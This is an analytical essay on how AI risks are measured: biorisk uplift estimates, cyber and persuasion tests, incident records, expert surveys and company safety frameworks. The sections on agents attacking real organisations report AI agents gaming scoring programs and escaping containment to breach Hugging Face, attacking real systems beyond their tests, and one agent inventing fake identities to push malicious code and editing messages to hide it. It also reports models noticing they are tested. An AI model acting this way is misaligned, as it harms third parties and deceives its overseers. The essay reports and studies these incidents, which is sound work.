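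Researchers can test in a controlled setting whether a model acts without supervision, for example by copying itself to another computer or resisting being switched off. These tests are also limited, because each gives evidence about only one ability, and a system would need many such abilities working together to escape human control.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many deaths to expect if a trial found that a model enables an extra tenth of beginners to make a virus. The estimate covers one pathway, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic.

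He imagines a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. He then estimates how each factor would change. In this table, the number before an arrow is without such a system and the number after it is with one:

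| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would not be caught or otherwise stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

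The last row is the product of the other four. (Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who *would* be caught, but his definition and totals fit the share who would not be.) Adding up the groups gives 0.008 attempts per year without the system and 0.057 with it. Righetti guesses that one attempt in five would turn into an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each factor, give 0.15% and 1.0%.

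Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic starts. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths per year, but he reports 2,000, rising to 14,000 with AI. His figures are lower because they are medians from his simulations, which a few extremely deadly outcomes hardly affect. Those outcomes would raise an average a lot, so his figures are probably too low for anyone who worries mainly about the worst cases.

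The trial result accounts for only part of the increase. In the estimate, it makes graduates 11 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but Righetti also assumes that twice as many graduates and other people would try once success seemed more likely. Without that assumption, the yearly chance would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

Righetti's ranges for expected deaths are very wide, from 146 to 35,000 per year without the system and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) reviewed the model and gave middle estimates of 2,000 deaths without AI and 8,000 with it. They had read his draft first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. He also drew on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey whose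 participants had not seen his estimates.

Despite its uncertainty, the calculation gives a company some idea of what a 10-point result would mean before anyone has to argue about a particular model. Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion per year, which is OpenAI's threshold for severe harm in its safety rules. The mid-2025 models in the Boston trial probably fell short of his laboratory threshold, though that trial used different tasks and ran for two months instead of three.

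### How far to trust the experts in the chain

Murray and colleagues model cyber risk in a similar way, but start from benchmark scores. They found more risk with AI in seven of nine scenarios, which is less striking because they had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They also assumed that attackers could use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities, as if no safeguard worked.

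Other choices may have pushed the estimates down. Simulated experts predicted less total risk than human experts where both gave estimates, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Eight of the nine scenarios used only simulated experts. Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out.

The biology trial is a rare check on human forecasts. The experts and forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to finish, but only 5.2% did. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate. If specialists can be wrong by a factor of five about an eight-week trial, their guesses about how many people would attempt mass murder could easily be further off. Errors can also understate the danger, since forecasters who have just overestimated one model may underestimate the next.

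Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still better than words, because numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, that is evidence against the model, whereas a warning that risk will increase "significantly" is almost impossible to refute. Checking predictions against outcomes works well for common crimes such as phishing, but less well for rare events. If an attack is estimated to have a 1% chance of happening each year, a decade without one would be only weak evidence against the estimate, since that would happen about 90% of the time even if the estimate were right.

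Rodriguez and colleagues identified the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Measuring costs avoids some of the guesswork about probabilities, but if attacks become half as expensive, someone still has to guess how many more there will be.

### What these tests can miss

Murray and colleagues base their risk estimates on the hardest benchmark task a model can do. Once a model can solve every task, the estimated risk stops rising even if the model's ability keeps growing.

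Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model shared its developer's aims. This is a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. A model can pretend to be well behaved, and it might pretend to be incompetent, but it can't fake a successful break-in. Success on a capability test is therefore stronger evidence than failure.

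Tests of specific abilities can miss harms that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that GPT-4o had become so agreeable that it endorsed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge would not have caught this either. Developers can now add a test for excessive agreement, but only because the harm has already happened.

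AI uplift is particularly hard to measure in biology. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that biological data are uncertain, that results vary from place to place, and that much laboratory skill comes only from practice. These problems make it difficult to establish how well people do without AI, which is the baseline needed to calculate uplift.

### Compared with tests of persuasion

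On Righetti's assumptions, one successful biological attack could kill millions of people. A persuasive conversation changes at most one mind, so persuasion could do that much damage only through a great many conversations or by persuading someone with a lot of power. Wrongly declaring a model safe is therefore likely to do far more harm in biology than in persuasion, which justifies expensive tests of biological abilities even though an attack is unlikely in any given year.

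Persuasion is much easier to measure than laboratory uplift. Researchers can ask people what they think after 15 minutes, and the contest between AI and human persuaders produced almost 19,000 conversations, whereas the biology trial took eight weeks and produced nine successes. Cyber tests are easier still, because they need no participants and a computer can score them. But a persuasion experiment leaves out most of what determines the harm to a society, such as whether people pay attention, what rival arguments they hear and how quickly the effect fades. A 32-step simulated cyberattack covers much more of the path to harm.

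The tests also differ in how much warning they can give. Models have already beaten champion debaters, so another high persuasion score would add little, and it would be more useful to track how many people such models reach. In biology, manual laboratory work still seems to be a serious obstacle for beginners, so a good test could detect that obstacle weakening before an attack happens. Tests of models' ability to do AI research could in principle give the earliest warning, since faster research would bring every other dangerous ability closer, but they are the least trustworthy.

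Laboratory trials may be too slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, about eight months after it began. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and nobody can recall them after release. By the time a trial reveals a dangerous ability, a model with the same ability could be freely available. Developers could avoid some of this delay by running cheap computer-based tests on every new model and starting a laboratory trial before release if the scores rise sharply. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

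## Willingness, reach and recorded harm as measures

A model that can break into a company's network does no damage if it never tries to, or if it can't connect to the network. Capability tests don't measure a model's propensity (how likely it is to try) or its access (the tools, passwords, permissions and internet connection it has), so evaluators need to measure these separately. Reach matters too, because a rare fault in a chatbot with a hundred million users can hurt more people than a common fault in one with a thousand.

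### Two systems with the same ability

Imagine two AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. Both succeed in 10% of the break-ins they attempt, so they get the same score on a hacking test. Nobody asks them to attack anyone, but each occasionally attacks a real computer because that would help it finish a task. Then

attempts = tasks per year × share of tasks with internet access × share of those that lead to an attack

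As in the earlier attack example, each success causes 10,000 units of harm, half of which is not stopped or undone. The number of tasks stands for reach, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Tasks per year | With internet access | Lead to an attack | Attempts | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 1 million | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 units |
| Second agent, if more willing | 1 million | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 50,000 units |
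| Second agent, if it has more access | 1 million | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50,000 units |
| Second agent, if it has more reach | 10 million | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50,000 units |
| Second agent, if all three | 10 million | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 units |

In the last row, the second agent's expected harm is a thousand times the first's. Making the first agent succeed at every break-in would only multiply its expected harm by ten. More access can also increase the harm from each successful break-in.

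Access is probably the easiest of the three to measure in advance, because an operator can list what a system may use. A developer can count users only after release. Propensity is the hardest to measure, because it can change with the situation or even with a model's settings, which affected Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at harmful persuasion. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If an agent attacks in 1 of 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will show no attack about 90% of the time.

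A model's willingness to cause harm matters less when a person intends the harm. If anyone can download the model, a criminal can often train away its refusals, so its willingness at release is a poor guide to misuse.

### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the exercises, and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to noze's *The METR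 investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents needed hacking ability to do this, but OpenAI had deliberately tested for that ability. It hadn't asked them to attack another company, so willingness was the deciding factor. The agents also seem to have escaped an environment that should have contained them. Ability and access therefore aren't fully separate, since a good enough hacker can give itself more access.

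The agents' motive is less certain. OpenAI initially said, according to the technology news site The Decoder, that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the exercises. The investigators later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Either way, the agents were trying to get a better score, and harming Hugging Face was a side effect. But inferring motives from an agent's records is risky, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

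A test of one agent at a time could easily have missed this behaviour. If only 1 agent in 1,000 would start such an attack by itself, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would. The others then only have to be willing to join. The 500 or so that didn't take part may have been unwilling or may never have come across the plan.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet and got into a real organisation's systems. Human error had given the models this access. Their instructions said they had no internet access, so at first they had good reason to infer that the targets were part of the exercise.

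The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking.
- Mythos 5 worked out that it was on the live internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model, the newest, concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have.

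All three models had the ability and the access to break in, so their behavior differed because of what they believed and how they acted on it. The newest model was the most careful, which is encouraging, but three incidents are far too few to show a trend. Clearer information about what was real might have stopped Mythos 5, but Opus 4.7 already knew what was real, so the two failed in different ways.

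The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to see whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents acted against real targets outside the test in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

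The worst incident lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. An agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted".

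Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the agents also had no explicit instructions about what they mustn't do on the internet. The lack of instructions may have contributed to the deception, although most human testers wouldn't need a rule against inventing colleagues. The institute is also unsure how far the agent believed that the situation was fictional.

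The maintainer's refusal came in one of the few real cases of an AI system trying to manipulate an expert. A maintainer can read the code and has good reason to distrust strangers, whereas participants in persuasion experiments had little reason to check what they were told. One failed attempt can't show how often others would succeed, but it suggests that a high score for persuading strangers about pensions may not predict success with people whose job is to check.

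In these tests, Anthropic found 3 incidents in 141,006 runs (1 in 47,000), while AISI found 10 in 122 (8%), a rate almost 4,000 times as high. Most of this gap is probably due to access, since Anthropic's agents should have been offline and AISI's were online by design. The tests, models and safety filters also differed. Anyone who reports how often a model misbehaves should therefore also report what it had access to.

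AISI's result is weaker evidence about the five models that took no such action. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about 17. A model that misbehaves in 16% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 17 runs.

After the incident, AISI planned tighter network controls and better monitoring, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026). These measures reduce the models' access and make it more likely that someone stops an attack. They don't change the models' ability or willingness to attack, but an operator can introduce them within days, much faster than retraining a model.

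### Bad advice from models that mean to help

A system can also do harm through advice meant to help. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested the advice that models give to people with very few options, such as refugees without papers and workers whose employer holds their passport. They wrote 400 messages asking for help, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. The messages only hint at what limits the person's choices, so the model has to work it out. People from 37 countries checked 200 of the messages and correctly recognised the situation in 189.

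One message comes from an Afghan girl whom traffickers force to beg in Tehran. She wants to send money home, but a man takes everything she gets. Gemini 3 Flash suggested that she negotiate with him if it was safe. GPT-5.5 suggested contacting the police, who would be more likely to detain her than protect her.

The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash score the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5. On the harm scale, a higher score means safer advice. The harm score is the average of one rating for whether following the advice could lead to injury, arrest or death, and another for whether it could lead to punishment by the person's family, employer or community. The researchers also score "capability", a term they take from the economist Amartya Sen, which here means whether the person could actually follow the advice. This score appears in the table as feasibility.

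| Model | Understands the situation | Feasibility of advice | Safety of advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.59 |
| LFM2-24B | 2.11 | 1.51 | 1.91 |

The four weakest models gave the least safe advice, all scoring about 2 for safety. Among the other 11 models, each extra point for feasibility went with only about 0.2 extra points for safety. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more feasible advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly lower for safety.

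The better models also sounded more caring. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.76 for tone but only 3.08 for safety. A frightened person may well take a warm answer as a sign of good advice.

The scoring rules probably make progress look smaller than it has been. An answer that treats leaving the country as a simple procedure can't score above 3 for physical harm, however good the rest of it is. The model that scored harm also had the person's full background, so it could mark an answer down for a danger that the message barely hinted at. Weak models may even have scored higher by being vague, since vague answers contain fewer specific suggestions that could be dangerous. The 15 models scored included Gemini 3.5 Flash, though a second scoring model, from OpenAI, mostly agreed with the first one's scores on a subset.

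The benchmark doesn't measure uplift, because it has no comparison with the advice these people would get from a friend or a search engine. But it is evidence of a harm that depends more on reach than on ability. If 1 in 10,000 of the 121 million people who used the leading chatbots each day in March 2025 asked a question like these, about 12,000 people a day would be asking one.

### What incident records contain

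Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded in three public databases since 2016. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled each incident by type of risk (one of 24), who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organisations provided or used the system. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

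The researchers then checked whether companies had warned investors about these types of risk. Companies that report to the SEC, the US financial regulator, must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

| | Incidents | Type of risk never disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
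| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Harm to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 169 | 98% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

The labels don't record which abilities a system had, so the study can't show whether persuasive or generally capable systems cause more harm. Its "capability layer" category covers 1,107 of the matched incidents, but this label only means that the harm came from the system's own performance. When driver-assistance software causes a crash, the problem is usually too little ability. Better software would reduce such incidents, so the total could fall even while models' hacking abilities became more dangerous.

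Deliberate misuse, such as scam adverts with faked videos, makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents. The main reason is that the records often don't name a company that provided or used the system. The matched incidents also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately owned and did not file these reports. The study is therefore much better evidence about large listed companies such as Alphabet and Tesla than about the developers of the most capable models or the people who misuse them.

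Company reports are a poor measure of harm to society. They cover car crashes and faulty chatbots, which can cost a company money, but include almost nothing about damage to public information. For example, changes to Google's search system cut visits to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet mentioned no risk of this type in its reports before or after. The reports exist to protect investors, so this omission doesn't necessarily break the rules.

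The 50% disclosure figure is based on a lenient standard, since a sentence as vague as "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count. Companies have disclosed more types of risk since ChatGPT came out, but seldom because of their own experience. Of the 972 times a company began disclosing a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company.

### Harm that nobody records

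Incident databases depend mostly on journalists, so Allmendinger and colleagues warn that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A trend in the records can also mislead, because

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices and reports

If actual incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while the reported share doubles from 10% to 20%, recorded incidents rise from 100 to 300. The recorded count triples even though actual incidents increase by only half.

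Manipulation by a chatbot is much harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves a wreck and usually a police report. The person manipulated may never find out, and no outsider sees the conversation. Records therefore probably undercount manipulation more than crashes, which is a reason not to treat a low count of manipulation cases as evidence that persuasion is harmless.

Incidents inside AI companies can also stay hidden until someone looks for them. Anthropic found its three incidents only by going back through its tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, and METR wants companies to log them systematically. A company may prefer to keep quiet about such failures, but it may also gain from publicity about its models' power. Some commentators suspected that the 2026 incidents were a stunt, though that is hard to believe of a government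 institute that had to admit its own test went wrong.

Better reporting still wouldn't reveal much about rare catastrophes, because a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 20% each year, four years would pass without one 41% of the time. Records from earlier years also provide little evidence about current systems, which can do things that earlier ones could not. A database that simply counts incidents would count a faked photograph the same as an epidemic.

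### Asking experts instead

For harms with no record, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

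The survey used the same 24 types of risk as the incident study. For each type they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments took no additional measures:

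| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With affordable safety measures, their estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competition, but stayed above 5% for every risk.

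The order of the top five means very little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 points. The inclusion of competition and concentration of power is more interesting, because neither is an ability of an AI system, so no capability test would detect them. Companies also rarely mention concentration of power to investors, and had never disclosed it as a risk in 38 of the 40 matched incidents of that kind.

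The survey can't show whether persuasion is more dangerous than other abilities, because the experts gave one answer for all "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes persuasion, hacking, weapons development and political strategy.

When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to name their three biggest concerns, there was little agreement. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Disinformation came third with 22.1%, although it was not among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but 20th for severity. One possible reason the rankings differ is that experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but could choose their concerns from the full list.

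The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and they disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and concentration of power. People who study AI risks are probably also more worried about them than other experts. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

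The definition of catastrophe is also a problem. In an estimate for bioterrorism, Righetti valued about 12,000 deaths at $100 billion. At that rate, a million deaths would be worth about $8 trillion, more than 80 times the survey's threshold for financial losses. An expert thinking of money could therefore reasonably give a far higher probability than one thinking of deaths, even if they agreed about what AI would do.

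## Which measures companies and laws have adopted

Companies and lawmakers need rules for when a developer should run more tests, add safeguards or hold a model back, even before experts agree on which AI risks are worst. Most companies base these rules on specific dangerous abilities, while the main laws start from the amount of computation used in training. Policies differ on whether to cover persuasion. OpenAI once tracked it alongside hacking and biological weapons but dropped it in 2025, the same year that Google DeepMind and the EU's code for AI developers included it.

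### Persuasion in OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its set of rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models' ability to act by themselves. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place. These were the levels for persuasion:

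| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
| --- | --- |
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could make it nearly free. This has partly come true. A 14-minute conversation with a professional canvasser in the 2025–26 experiments cost about £33, at £140 an hour, while Chen and colleagues ran their chatbot for about 5 cents per conversation. But anyone using a chatbot to persuade people still has to pay to get their attention, and the four levels don't account for that cost.

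The best models of 2026 are clearly more persuasive than a randomly chosen person, so they have reached at least the medium level. It is unclear whether they have reached the high level. They beat champion debaters, but the "country-wide change agent" that defines the high level is presumably someone like the leader of a mass movement, who also has followers, a reputation and press coverage. Current models seem to fall between an ordinary person and such a leader, and the scale has no level there. A cautious reader could rate them high, in which case the 2023 rules would have blocked their release. This ambiguity was a good reason to write a better scale, but not necessarily to stop measuring persuasion.

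### The five criteria, applied to persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, tracks only biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

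- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario within the area would cause severe harm as defined above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021.
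- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and refers to its definition of severe harm, but it doesn't discuss each criterion.

Persuasion could plausibly cause severe harm, but it would have to reach an enormous number of people. If refusing a vaccine raises a person's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, it would take 2 million refusals to cause 2,000 deaths. If a chatbot changes the minds of 4% of the people it talks to, and 14% of that effect carries over outside an experiment, as in the earlier election example, it would have to talk to about 360 million people to cause that many refusals. Even if the whole effect carried over, it would have to talk to 50 million. The owner of a very popular chatbot could do that, but a small propaganda group almost certainly could not. Fraud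 would also have to reach many people. If each victim lost $10,000, a swindler would need 20 million of them to take $200 billion.

Harms that require persuading only a few people are harder to rule out. One persuaded official could start a war, and one persuaded engineer could let a dangerous system escape. There was no good evidence about such cases in April 2025, and there is hardly any now.

The definition's choice of units also partly determines which harms count as severe. A rigged election kills nobody by itself and has no agreed monetary value, so it counts only if it later leads to something like a war or an economic collapse. Yet in 2023 OpenAI gave effects on elections and democracy as the reason for its "high" level of persuasion. Anyone who thinks losing a democracy is severe in itself will reject the definition, and experiments can't settle that disagreement.

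The case for calling persuasion measurable has become stronger since April 2025. OpenAI's tests at the time relied heavily on ratings and on models persuading other models, but researchers have since measured how models changed people's opinions in tens of thousands of conversations. However, the criterion requires tests that closely track severe harm, and these experiments don't. A conversation's effect on opinions barely predicted whether people signed a petition, so it is an even weaker guide to effects on a whole country.

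But OpenAI would have trouble applying this criterion as strictly to biology, because the Boston laboratory trial suggests that written tests don't closely track the potential for an epidemic either. OpenAI can supplement those tests with laboratory studies, and it could similarly supplement persuasion tests with field experiments.

Whether persuasion is net new depends on what counts as the outcome. A small group could now hold a million expert-level conversations in a week for a few cents each, which nobody could have done in 2021. But if the outcome is a million changed minds, campaigns could already achieve that with adverts, perhaps at a similar cost per person. OpenAI's wording includes cost and the type of attacker, so persuasion probably meets this criterion, and more clearly now than in April 2025, when the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as an ordinary person.

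Persuasion does worst on the last criterion. Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months, and people can hear the other side in the meantime. But a vote or a bank transfer is much harder to reverse than an opinion, and an elected government usually stays in power for years.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no technical reason to exclude persuasion except this criterion. He argues that persuasion could become impossible to undo or stop because the model would persuade people not to try. A model at the old critical level could also convince people that it wasn't at that level. That is a problem for anyone who judges a model by talking to it, but less of one for a randomised experiment, because a researcher can detect the effect by comparing thousands of strangers with a control group, without talking to the model. No current model is nearly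 that persuasive, so his argument is a stronger reason to keep measuring persuasion than to treat today's models as critical.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, even though faster AI research doesn't kill anyone directly, because a hard-to-follow acceleration could have severe consequences that are difficult to predict. The same could be said of a system that can change the minds of people in power. OpenAI may still be right to treat the two differently, since self-improvement could make every other danger arrive sooner, but it hasn't explained why indirect harm is enough reason to track self-improvement and not persuasion.

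### Whether society can handle the problem

OpenAI's main argument for the change is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. It also supports C2PA, a group that sets standards for showing where digital content came from, and state laws on the same subject.

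This argument is fairly good for persuasion at its current level. The damage depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches, and OpenAI can observe that only after release. Its discovery of the Iranian operation with the invented reporters shows that monitoring can work. A test before release would have shown only that the model could write a convincing article, which was already known.

These measures have gaps. Labels that show where a video came from don't help much when people already know they are talking to a chatbot, and participants in experiments changed their minds despite knowing this. Usage rules bind OpenAI's customers, but not people who use a downloaded model. OpenAI also can't investigate misuse of a model that runs on someone else's computers.

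Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But he argues that, even with advance warning, society couldn't cope with a model that can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. He adds that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He also objects that OpenAI didn't even make persuasion a "research category", its label for areas that don't meet the criteria but still need work.

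This is the hardest part of the decision to defend. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category even though it says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and persuasion is far easier to study. Two research categories still cover parts of persuasion. "Long-range autonomy" includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and "undermining safeguards" includes deception, but neither covers influence on the public.

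Reactions elsewhere were mixed. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article in Fortune, quote Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its own usage guidelines. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive abilities were still contested. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, was much more critical, arguing that the decision ignores context because persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. An average taken over adults on a survey website would miss most of these differences.

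An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended OpenAI, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion is ambiguous, since it can also be used to talk people out of conspiracy theories. But OpenAI tracks biology even though knowledge of viruses also helps people make vaccines.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as their systems approach them. The timing looks bad, since OpenAI had already rated one model a medium risk for persuasion, and models became more persuasive afterwards. But it doesn't prove the commercial motive that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, suspected. OpenAI also began tracking self-improvement as a separate category in the same update, which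 would be strange if its only aim were to make releases easier.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the 2025 framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date to 2023.

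OpenAI had apparently not published the new version of its framework by early December 2026, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the old threshold to rate Astra as critical, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI set out safeguards for Astra separately.

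It is therefore too early to say whether persuasion will return. The changes OpenAI has described mostly don't concern it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company isolates models during training, monitors what they do and checks whether its protections match both the model's capabilities and the model's access. These measures are a sensible response to the Hugging Face break-in, but they wouldn't reveal whether a model has become much better at changing people's minds.

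OpenAI has also changed its Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency, and includes guidance for models to help people make their own decisions. A model that followed it faithfully would probably not manipulate anyone. But OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, which weakens the case for relying on it instead of tests.

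### What other developers do

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold is for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe additional harm is likely. This is closer to a measure of harm than OpenAI's old scale, because a model can't cross it just by scoring high at persuading strangers about pensions.

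Google's threshold is also much harder to apply. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be well below it, but there is no established way to convert an odds ratio from an experiment into expected harm to a country. A model that doubled the odds of people switching sides could be below the threshold when used in a small experiment on food supplements and above it when used by a government. Still, the threshold gives Google a reason to keep paying for large experiments on people, and outsiders can use the results.

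The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research but none for persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of persuasion but said that nobody understood the capability well enough yet to make commitments about it. That reason was more candid than saying the harm can't be severe, but the same uncertainty applies to automated AI research. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz traces OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable to Meta, and notes that OpenAI's old framework was unusual among companies' frameworks in covering persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab measures persuasion and calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level.

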